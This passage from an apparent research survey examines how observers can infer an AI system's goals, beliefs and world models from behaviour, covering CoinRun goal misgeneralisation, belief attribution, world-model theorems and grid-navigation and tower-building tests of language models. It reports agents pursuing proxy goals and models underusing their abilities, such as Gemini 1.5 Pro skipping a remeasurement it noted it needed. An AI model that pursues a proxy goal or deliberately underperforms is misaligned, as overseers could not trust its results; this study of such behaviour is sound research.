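Bellot and colleagues also weaken their assumptions one at a time. For each treatment in the original example, the table gives a lower bound on how much better the AI thinks that treatment is than the other. A positive number would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means the observer has learned nothing.

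| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z is fixed at 1 and the AI is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| As in the top row, but the AI pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90% of cases where the treatment works | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Z is 1 for 90% of the new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
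| Something unspecified has changed Z | −1 | −1 |

The result in the last row holds generally. If the observer knows only that the rule determining some variable has changed, no amount of observation in the old environment can rule out any decision in the new one. Observing the system in several environments where it is competent tightens the bounds, as does knowing some of the causal relationships.

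These are worst cases over every model that fits the data, including some that nobody would take seriously. A doctor might well think it absurd, for example, that lowering a patient's blood pressure would reverse the effects of both treatments. An observer willing to assign probabilities to the AI's possible models could make a useful forecast where the theorem gives none. The forecast would depend on those probabilities as well as on the AI's behaviour, much as the choice between the rational and anti-rational mouse depends on a normative assumption.

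### One training record, two goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this problem in CoinRun, the video game that Ward and colleagues used to illustrate intention. The agent trained on the usual levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, and received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. An agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to get to the end would therefore behave the same way on every training level. MEG has the same limitation, because it covers only the situations a system meets.

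When the coin was elsewhere, the agent often ran on to the end of the level, as in Ward and colleagues' example, and still got past obstacles and enemies skilfully. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. They distinguish it from failures of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

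The score alone can be misleading, because an agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the original experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. A baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent got it only about 3.6 percentage points more often. That small advantage may come from learning to avoid monsters and lava. In the original experiment, however, the agent misgeneralised less often than a different baseline, even when every coin in training was at the end of the level. It is therefore hard to say whether the agent was weakly drawn to the coin or not drawn to it at all.

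The remedy, as Amin and Singh's analysis suggests, is to vary the environment. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place on some of the levels, and the more often they did this, the less often the agents ran past it. Less variety can be enough, since *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. These experiments changed the agents' training, so they show how to get an agent that pursues coins. Finding out what an existing agent pursues only requires moving the coin in the test.

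CoinRun differs from the three readings of the mouse because the observer's record didn't include what the agent does when the coin is somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, which would include that behaviour. In CoinRun, a few new levels were enough to show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. They didn't show whether its goal was to move right, as Langosco and colleagues describe it, or to reach the end of the level, as the replication describes it. A level that ended on the left would separate those two.

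Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a milder case in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in a grid drawn as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. This behaviour fits a model that seeks the key only to open the door, but also one that seeks keys in general.

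The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards it. In another grid, with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. Reaching the goal square was clearly still its main aim, since it did so in 98.9% of runs without the door. But an observer who had seen only the grids with doors, and concluded that the key was purely a means to an end, would have been wrong about roughly one run in six.

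## Whether goal-directed behaviour implies beliefs and planning inside

Bellot and colleagues could put limits on a system's choices only by assuming that it acts on an internal model of the world, and none of the behavioural tests establishes that it does. Investigators who can see how a system works can examine whether its internal states change as beliefs should, but those who can see only its behaviour need an argument that nothing without a world model could behave that way.

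### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor's *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) assumes that the observer already knows how a machine works. The machine has a set of internal states, and its current state and latest input determine the probability of each next state. To interpret the machine, the observer supplies a model of how some hidden part of the world changes and produces the machine's inputs. The observer also assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability for each condition the hidden part could be in.

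The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Write P_y for the belief assigned to state y. If the machine can move from y to y′ when it receives the input s, then for every h

P_y(next condition is h and next input is s) = P_y(next input is s) × P_y′(condition is h).

In words, the belief in y′ must be the one that a Bayesian reasoner in y would reach after receiving s.

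Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent can't see directly and has to infer. The observer now looks for a POMDP that meets two conditions:

- the machine's beliefs follow Bayes' rule, allowing for the effects of its own actions;
- in every state, the machine takes the action that maximises expected reward given its belief.

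If there is such a POMDP, Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. In their example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of one of two hidden conditions. The machine's action changes when that number passes 0.1188. A machine with two states is easier to check by hand.

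Suppose a mechanical mouse has two states, L and R. At each step it smells cheese from the left or from the right. Whatever its previous state, a smell from the left puts it in L and a smell from the right puts it in R. It steps left when in L and right when in R.

The observer might suppose that somebody places the cheese on a random side before every step, and that the smell comes from the correct side 80% of the time. After a smell from the left, a Bayesian reasoner would put the probability that the cheese is on the left at

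(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If L stands for this belief and R for its mirror image, the mouse always updates correctly. If finding the cheese gives a reward of 1, stepping left in L is also the best action. This simple reflex therefore qualifies as an agent with beliefs and a goal, and it also qualifies in other ways.

| What the observer supposes | Belief in L that the cheese is on the left | What the mouse wants |
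|---|---|---|
| Cheese placed at random, smell right 80% of the time | 0.8 | to find the cheese |
| Cheese placed at random, smell right 99% of the time | 0.99 | to find the cheese |
| Cheese placed at random, smell right 20% of the time | 0.2 | to avoid the cheese |
| Cheese never moves, smell always right | 1 | to find the cheese |

The last row doesn't violate Bayes' rule, even though the mouse keeps changing its mind about something it is certain can't change. A mouse in L is also certain that the next smell will come from the left, and Bayes' rule is undefined for an input with probability zero. Virgo and colleagues call such an input subjectively impossible and allow the machine to respond to it in any way. They mention stricter versions of the condition but leave them for later work.

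In the third row, the mouse has the opposite goal. Armstrong and Mindermann reversed a goal by making the planner perverse, but here the mouse is rational in every row and only its beliefs about the smell have changed.

The test doesn't depend on where the cheese really is, so it allows beliefs that are consistent but wrong. Virgo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a system that reasons well may find itself in an environment where its assumptions are false. An observer who knows that the first row describes the real environment could also require the mouse's beliefs to be accurate, which would exclude the other three. Bellot and colleagues made a similar assumption when they required their system to be grounded. Without an added requirement of this kind, the machine's workings don't determine which interpretation is correct, though Virgo and colleagues accept that a designer's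 intentions or an evolutionary history might favour one.

Interpretations can also disagree about what a machine's beliefs are about. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that keeps separate counts of smells from the left and from the right. It can be read as estimating how often smells come from the left, with every rate equally likely at the start. It can also be read, using only the difference between the counts, as deciding whether that rate is 75% or 25%. After 12 smells from the left and 8 from the right, the estimate under the first reading is 13/22, or about 59%. Under the second, the machine favours 75% at odds of 3⁴ = 81 to 1.

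### When noise removes the beliefs

The consistency condition excludes some interpretations. Suppose the mechanical mouse's memory slips once in a million steps, so that a smell from the left occasionally puts it in R. L and R must then both represent what a Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same evidence, so they must represent the same belief, regardless of how often the slips occur. Virgo and colleagues prove more generally that if every state can follow every other state on every input, all the states must represent the same belief.

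By this test, a mouse that never errs can have beliefs about the cheese, but one error in a million steps would leave it with no meaningful ones. This is a good reason to think the exact condition is too strict for physical systems, which always have some noise. Virgo and colleagues expect that one could write a similar condition for approximate reasoning, but they don't give one.

The condition is lax in another way. Biehl and Virgo note that it doesn't depend on how a machine came about, which matters in the method of Kenton and colleagues. Nor does it test whether the machine adapts. If the smell began to come from the wrong side most of the time, the mechanical mouse would keep following it. Kenton and colleagues would conclude that the mouse on its own is not an agent, but every interpretation in the table would still be consistent.

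### Attributing beliefs from behaviour alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe an observer who knows a system's policy but not its internal states. The observer attributes to the system an imagined environment in which some event counts as success. This attribution is permissible if the policy maximises the probability that success happens at least once. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) develops the mathematics of this approach.

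The main result is that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be a trivial one. A system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some attribution if and only if the system is deterministic. This is close to the earlier result about utility functions, except that the observer can now choose beliefs as freely as goals. McGregor and colleagues accept this consequence. They aim to define precisely what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and they take no position on whether a true agent needs something more.

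Beliefs attributed in this way can differ from a detached observer's. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be in the left or the right room. A mouse succeeds if it is ever in the room with the cheese, but it can't smell the cheese or tell when it has found it. The mouse visits the left room and learns nothing, so a detached observer still gives each room a probability of one half. But if the cheese was on the left, the mouse has already succeeded, so what it does next matters only if the cheese is on the right. A mouse that then goes to the right room and stays there is behaving as if it were certain that the cheese is there.

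In what McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering, the attributed belief updates on both what the system has sensed and the supposition that it hasn't yet succeeded. They prove that this always yields a permissible attribution for an ideal agent, but it can fail for one with limited memory. So a belief inferred from behaviour may partly reflect what matters to the system, not only its evidence.

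### Must an agent be built like an agent?

Almost anything can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals, so it is more useful to ask whether sufficiently impressive behaviour requires a particular internal structure. The *Agent-Structure Problem* page on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this discussion, is about whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents. The structure people have in mind usually includes some kind of search.

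Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on AI alignment, asked this question on the forum in 2019. An obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists an action for every possible history, without working anything out. For the mechanical mouse, which smells one of two things at each step, the hundredth step alone would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. A table of that size is still logically possible, and its behaviour could match any planner's.

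Garrabrant denies that the table is a direct counterexample, because the only way to fill it with good actions may be to use something built like an agent to find them. He therefore extends the conjecture to say that there must be an agent-like architecture in the program itself, its causal history, or the process that brought it to somebody's attention. The last option covers a program that prints every possible table. One of those tables plays brilliant chess, but picking it out requires something that can already recognise brilliant chess.

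This longer version fits Kenton and colleagues' account of thermostats and frozen policies, in which the agent includes the process that created the system. It is less useful for assessing the finished table, which can't compute a response to anything its planner didn't foresee.

Garrabrant doesn't think his question is well specified, and he mostly doubts that its terms can be defined so that the claim is true, useful and still in the spirit of the question. The forum discussion shows how easily the claim becomes trivial. A Sphex wasp repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, which doesn't look like planning. One could still attribute planning to it by treating the wasp and its ancestors as a single agent whose search took place over generations. But if a world model is anything that carries information about the world, and search is any process that yields information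 about outcomes, then hitting a target always involves both, more or less by definition.

### Steering the far-off parts of the world

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured more specifically that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states. He also conjectured that this probability approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or better at optimising. He doesn't use "search" to mean listing every action and checking its consequences, which he calls brute force.

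The word "robustly" was added after a reader prompted the correction. Without it, a nuclear bomb might qualify because it has predictable effects over a large area, even though it does the same thing whatever its surroundings are. A computer running a prepared attack on other computers also has widespread effects, but only until somebody fixes the flaw it exploits, whereas a system with a world model could look for another flaw.

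Natural selection is harder to exclude. A species can spread over a continent and reshape it, adapting as it goes, but it is hard to point to a world model or a planner in the process. A reader of Wentworth's proposal illustrated the difficulty with a computer that sends out simple robots every day to collect some resource. Each evening it identifies which robots collected the most and makes more like them. If there is any planning here, it is spread over the computer, the robots and the place where they work.

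The reader then imagined making this process faster. The computer uses video from the robots to train a program that predicts how well any robot policy will do, then searches for the policy with the best predicted performance. The system now clearly contains a world model and a planner, but they were added to save time.

Another argument from the same discussion supports the idea that efficiency is what matters. The claim is that for any agent with separate modelling and planning parts, one can build another that eventually reaches the same plans but mixes the two jobs, so that its memory never contains a complete world model. The mixed version will generally need more computation. If this is right, behaviour alone cannot guarantee that a system has separate parts inside. A theorem guaranteeing them would also have to limit the system's size or the computation available to it.

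A team led by the researcher Alex Altair proposed a form for such a theorem in 2024:

1. Run every policy in a class in every environment in another class, for t steps.
2. Keep the policies whose overall performance is within some margin δ of the ideal.
3. Of these, keep only the ones that have a description at most n bits long.
4. Show that each remaining policy has a degree of agent structure, on a scale from 0 to 1, of at least 1 − ε, where ε shrinks towards 0 as t grows and performance approaches the ideal.

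Step 3 removes the giant tables, which are about the longest possible descriptions of what they do. The limit can't be too tight, though, or it will remove the agents as well. The choice of environments also matters, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy that kept to the left-hand wall would solve every one.

For now, the team thinks of agent structure as a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. They haven't turned this into a measure, so step 4 isn't yet a mathematical statement that somebody could prove or refute. Altair says a disproof would be as exciting as a proof.

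### Extracting a world model from a policy

The good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, shows that under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. Many readers took it to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this doesn't follow, because a deterministic policy could be to do the same thing in every state, and such a policy wouldn't model the system.

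Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for world models. Their environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

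The agent receives a goal as an input, along with the history so far. The simplest goals are to bring about a particular state or action, either at once or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these in a fixed order, and a goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine by following set steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

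The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve. The agent doesn't have to satisfy the axioms of rational choice, and it can be built or trained in any way.

To extract the world model, the method asks the agent to choose between incompatible alternatives. Suppose an investigator can give the mouse on ice any goal but doesn't know that it moves as intended with probability 0.75. The investigator tells the mouse to try moving right from the middle square 100 times, returning to the middle after each try. With its first move, the mouse must commit to one of two tasks. The first requires at least k of the tries to succeed, and the second requires fewer than k to succeed.

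A mouse with the best possible policy chooses "at least k" for every k up to 75 and "fewer than k" from 76 onwards. The investigator tries different values of k, sees where the choice changes, and concludes that a move succeeds about 75% of the time. A less competent mouse's choices are still informative. If δ is 0.5, the mouse need only do half as well as the best policy, so it can choose wrongly when the two tasks are about equally likely to succeed. But it must still choose "at least k" for every k up to 73 and "fewer than k" from 78 onwards.

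In general, if P is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover it from the policy with

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.75, like the mouse's successful move, the bound has the following values.

| Depth of goals (n) | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best | Agent at least 10% as successful as the best |
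|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The right-hand column shows, surprisingly, that even an agent that usually fails must have a policy that encodes its environment accurately, provided it does no worse than this on long goals. Rare events are an exception. With n = 101, even for the more successful agent, the permitted error for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.015, so the agent may behave as though that transition never happens.

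The bound is uninformative when n is 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal for all its goals even if its policy puts no limit on what the transition probabilities could be, so a world model is necessary only when goals take several steps.

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from a record of random actions, and a longer record allowed it to generalise to deeper goals. Every version of the agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. They could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall from the best success rate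 was no more than 4%. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on an assumption that no real agent could meet. However, an environment with 20 states is tiny, and they leave methods for larger ones to future work.

The proof covers only agents that see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state and to settings with randomness.

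### Having a model without using it

In this theorem, "contains" means that somebody who knows the policy can calculate the transition probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan.

A lookup table like Garrabrant's that listed a good action for every history and every goal would satisfy all the theorem's assumptions. The investigator could extract a world model from it by asking the same either-or questions, even though the table would never have predicted anything. The theorem therefore establishes only one of the three parts of Altair's working definition, the world model, and only as information present somewhere in the policy.

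In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour could arise without explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a world model, so the difficulty of learning one is no longer a reason to prefer training methods that do without an explicit model. They are right that the agent has to acquire the information somehow. But Brooks's claim was about explicit representations, and a policy can encode the information without storing it in a form that the agent could consult.

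The theorem shows even less about whether the agent has goals of its own. It applies to a system that pursues whatever goal an investigator gives it, for many different goals. A perfectly obedient robot would meet these conditions without having a settled goal, but a mouse that wanted cheese and ignored all instructions would not. The investigator can't get the mouse to choose between tasks unrelated to cheese, so most of what it knows may never show in its behaviour.

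Richens and colleagues compare their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the policy and the environment. Their method infers the environment from the policy and the goal. Somebody who knows neither the goal nor the system's beliefs about its environment can't simply use one method to supply the missing input for the other, because a change in the attributed beliefs can compensate for a change in the attributed goal, as in the mechanical mouse example.

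One can adapt the theorem to recover the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. The agent must then be competent by the standards of its model, not in the real environment. But this assumes that the agent has such a model and acts on it fairly consistently, which is the point in question.

Changing the environment demands more of an agent than changing its goal. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose a mouse's world contains a cat and the smell of a cat, which normally occur together. To pursue any goal in that world, the mouse need only know how often they do. If somebody starts spraying cat scent around the room, it also needs to know that the smell doesn't produce cats. So a system that copes at once with many such changes gives better evidence of a detailed world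 model than one that follows many instructions in familiar surroundings. (A mouse that relearns its way around by trial and error after each change could manage without one.)

### Looking for planning in trained networks

Researchers can also train a probe to read a feature of the environment, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from a network's activations. To meet Dennett's condition on representations, they then alter those activations and check whether the network acts as if the board had changed.

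Richens and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. A probe learns from examples the researcher has labelled, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. They also think that altering the activations risks circular reasoning, since a network would respond consistently only if it already had a causal world model. That worry seems overstated, because the experiment can fail, and there is no particular reason to expect a network without such a model to pass it.

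Their own method needs neither labels nor access to the network's activations, but it can miss things that a probe would find. A network might represent a maze perfectly but plan its routes badly. It would then fail at many goals, and its choices would be poor evidence of what it represented, though a probe might still recover the map. The two methods are therefore useful checks on each other.

To show that a network plans, researchers would have to find more than a map or a set of transition probabilities inside it. They would have to find a representation in its activations of moves it has not yet made, and show that altering this representation changes those moves. The representation should also depend on where the moves would lead, because a network that had only stored a fixed route would pass the first two tests.

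In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make the level impossible. Richens and colleagues cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025) as evidence that planning can emerge in networks that nobody gave an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues found signs of internal plans in a network trained to play Sokoban, and reported that intervening on those plans changed what the network did. The theorem of Richens and colleagues can't provide this kind of evidence. However, the findings concern one kind of network in one game, and a lack of foresight does more harm in Sokoban than in most tasks.

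In March 2026, a post on LessWrong described language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits, which are computations with only a few steps in sequence. Such a model would store a great many short computations and apply whichever ones fitted the input text, without searching through possible futures.

A language model can't be a lookup table in Garrabrant's sense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, far more than any network could list. Each entry in a table inside the model must therefore cover a huge number of texts. A store of circuits could do that, because each circuit computes something from its input. The size argument that excludes ordinary tables from Altair's list of policies may not exclude a store of circuits.

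Even if the description is accurate, it doesn't conflict with the theorem about world models, because a store of shallow circuits that achieved enough long goals would encode the transition probabilities just as a planner would. It does cast doubt on planning, though whether the model plans depends on how much of its activity one counts as a single decision. Producing one token takes a fixed number of steps, which leaves little room for search. But a language model also takes its earlier output as input, so over many tokens it can write down an option, work out what would follow, reject it and try another, using only a short computation at each stage.

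The network with fixed weights that remembered its last run on the ice raised the same problem. A language model might be a collection of reflexes when judged one token at a time, but carry out a search when judged together with its written reasoning. One could test this by giving the model problems that need more and more steps in sequence, with and without letting it write anything down. If it did well only when it could write, that would suggest the search was taking place in the text.

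## Testing a language-model agent

Arghal and colleagues ran most of the checks described so far on one language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They compared its behaviour with ideal behaviour, changed its environment and probed its activations. The model received a whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and replied with one move at a time. They told it which symbol marked the goal square and asked for the shortest route. They therefore had a candidate goal from the start and had to find out how much of the model's behaviour it explained.

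### Finding the way to the goal

The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide, and their wall density ranged from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They used a search algorithm to find the best moves.

On average, 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Wall density mattered more, as all its moves were optimal in open rooms but only 67% were in mazes. Part of this drop is due to the scoring. In an open room, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so a random mover would make an optimal move up to half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is optimal, so a random mover would choose it a quarter of the time. Even in mazes, the goal predicts the model's moves much better than chance.

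The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, swapped rows with columns, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which leave the length of the shortest route unchanged. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected the model's success rate or accuracy (p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.95). Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model responds to what matters for the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

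This test may be weaker than it looks if the original grids already had starts and goals in random places, because reflecting them would only produce more grids of the same kind. A model that navigated better when the goal was on its right would do worse on some reflected grids and better on others, and the differences would cancel out. Comparing the model's performance by goal direction would reveal such a bias.

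### A key with nothing to open

The tests with keys resemble Ward and colleagues' experiments with guaranteed outcomes. The model always succeeded when it needed the key to open a door. Removing the door guaranteed the access that the key would have provided, yet the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent fetched the key because the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, an association the instructions may not fully suppress. Another possible cause is the prompt, which described how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door. It also stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, and the model may have taken this as an instruction. The researchers could check by deleting those lines or by describing the key as a decoration.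 The model may also have misread the grid and been unsure whether there was a door, in which case fetching the key was a sensible precaution.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In some layouts, almost any step off the best route is a step towards the key, so a model making random mistakes would seem drawn to it. The researchers don't report what share of mistakes went in the same direction when there was no key. The figure is also based on few moves, since 97% of the model's moves in that grid were optimal.

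The researchers did include a control in the grid with two equally short routes. With a key on one route, the model succeeded in 71% of runs and picked up the key in 67%. Without the key, it succeeded in 76%. Its paths in paired runs with and without the key overlapped by 66% on average, which they take as evidence that the key changed its behaviour. However, a model that ignored the key and chose between the routes at random would also take different routes in about half of the pairs. To show that the key attracted the model, we would need to know how often it took the key's route when the key wasn't there.

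### Reading the model's map

The researchers recorded the model's activations before it began to reason and again just before it gave its move. They trained each probe to classify a cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor from these activations and the cell's coordinates. A small neural-network probe classified about 70% of cells correctly before reasoning, and up to 76% on 11-by-11 grids. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, but it reproduced the walls poorly. After reasoning, its accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

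The researchers' inference that the model stores its map in a non-linear form doesn't follow from the linear probe's score of only 39%. To recognise the agent's cell, a probe has to compare the coordinates it was given with a position encoded in the activations. That comparison is not linear, however simply the model stores the position. The 70% also needs a baseline. If the outer ring of every grid is wall, as in the prompt's example, a probe using only the cell's coordinates and the grid's size could correctly label 40 of the 121 cells in an 11-by-11 grid.

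Arghal and colleagues then used the decoded maps to ask whether the model's mistakes made sense in the light of its apparent beliefs.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
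| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal pursuit. This is plausible, but the decoded maps don't predict the model's moves better than the real grid does. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Some mistakes will match an inaccurate map by chance, especially in open grids, where several moves are optimal. The maps explain a smaller share of mistakes when walls leave fewer optimal moves, as we would expect if the matches were due to chance.

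The map accounted for more of the agent's moves when the researchers allowed it to contain three, five or ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. Any list of extra positions would have helped, just as being free to choose the mechanical mouse's beliefs made it rational whatever goal it was assumed to have. A better control would blur the real grid at random by the same amount and count how many mistakes that explained.

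Arghal and colleagues looked for plans by training another network to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The network had to predict all ten at once so that it couldn't infer later moves from its earlier guesses. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using those from after. The activations from before reasoning were more informative for sequences of five moves or more, and the network got the first five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the overall route to the next step.

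The 7.3% accuracy over five moves is well above the 0.1% expected from uniform guessing, but some of the apparent planning may reflect only information about the goal's general direction. A network that encoded only that the goal was below and to the right could narrow each move to two options and get all five right about 3% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information they had decoded. They copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, and checked whether the model's move changed. Copying a single layer never changed it in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had read the map. Copying every layer did change the move, but doing that for the part of the prompt that contains the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. By Dennett's condition, nobody has yet established that the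 decoded map is a representation the model acts on. The researchers also regard the causal link as an open question.

### Lack of ability or lack of effort

A model that gets lost in a large maze may be bad at navigating or may not be trying very hard. Arghal and colleagues ran into this problem when they hid parts of the grid until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also went back to known dead ends. The researchers couldn't distinguish weak ability from weak goal pursuit, so they left these grids out of the main study.

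*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt and colleagues, tackles the problem by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

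Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are random numbers between 5 and 10 cm. On average, two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. If it can measure well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm, it has gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8 ≈ 0.67. A less capable model that averaged 16.2 cm would score 1 if that was the best it could do.

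For each of four tasks, the researchers estimate the achievable result by testing the necessary abilities separately. In the tower task, they ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations in which they add similar errors to the true heights and stack the two blocks that seem tallest.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
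|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers despite disturbances | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Build them without knowing the heights | All of the above |

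One disturbance replaced a fifth of the agent's actions with random ones, and the other added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to a fifth of the environment's replies.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and noted that it should probably measure them again. It went ahead without doing so, even though four of its readings were within 1.7 cm of each other and a single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm.

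The score can also distinguish between models that perform similarly. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. They therefore scored lower on goal-directedness in the combined task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Ranking them by their willingness to rebuild a tower that kept collapsing gave a similar order, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level that its abilities allowed. To check whether models simply did worse in long conversations, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The results were generally better than on the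 whole task.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was equally half-hearted about both would score 1, because its lack of effort would look like lack of ability. A model might also stop measuring because its developers trained it to be brief. It would then be pursuing another goal, and the score covers only the goal in the prompt. (That goal at least concerns towers and not the model's own text, so it avoids the trivial scores that MEG gives when text is the target.)

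The same approach could help with the mazes. Researchers could test separately how well GPT-OSS-20B locates the goal, finds a route on a map and follows a given route, then calculate how often a model with those abilities should succeed.

### Recovering motives that researchers had assigned

A verdict about a system's goals is hard to check when nobody knows what the goals are. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule avoided this problem by assigning the goals. They had Meta's language model Llama 3.1-8B play a text-based dungeon game as 36 different characters. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". Starace and Soule call these outlooks belief systems, though they are closer to values than to beliefs about the world.

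They then trained classifiers to identify the character from its play, using about 1.2 million recorded steps from 10,338 games. They also applied the classifiers to games played by three other models.

| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | Llama 3.1-8B | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 25% | 98–100% | 59–64% |
| Belief system | 11% | 34% | 11–22% |

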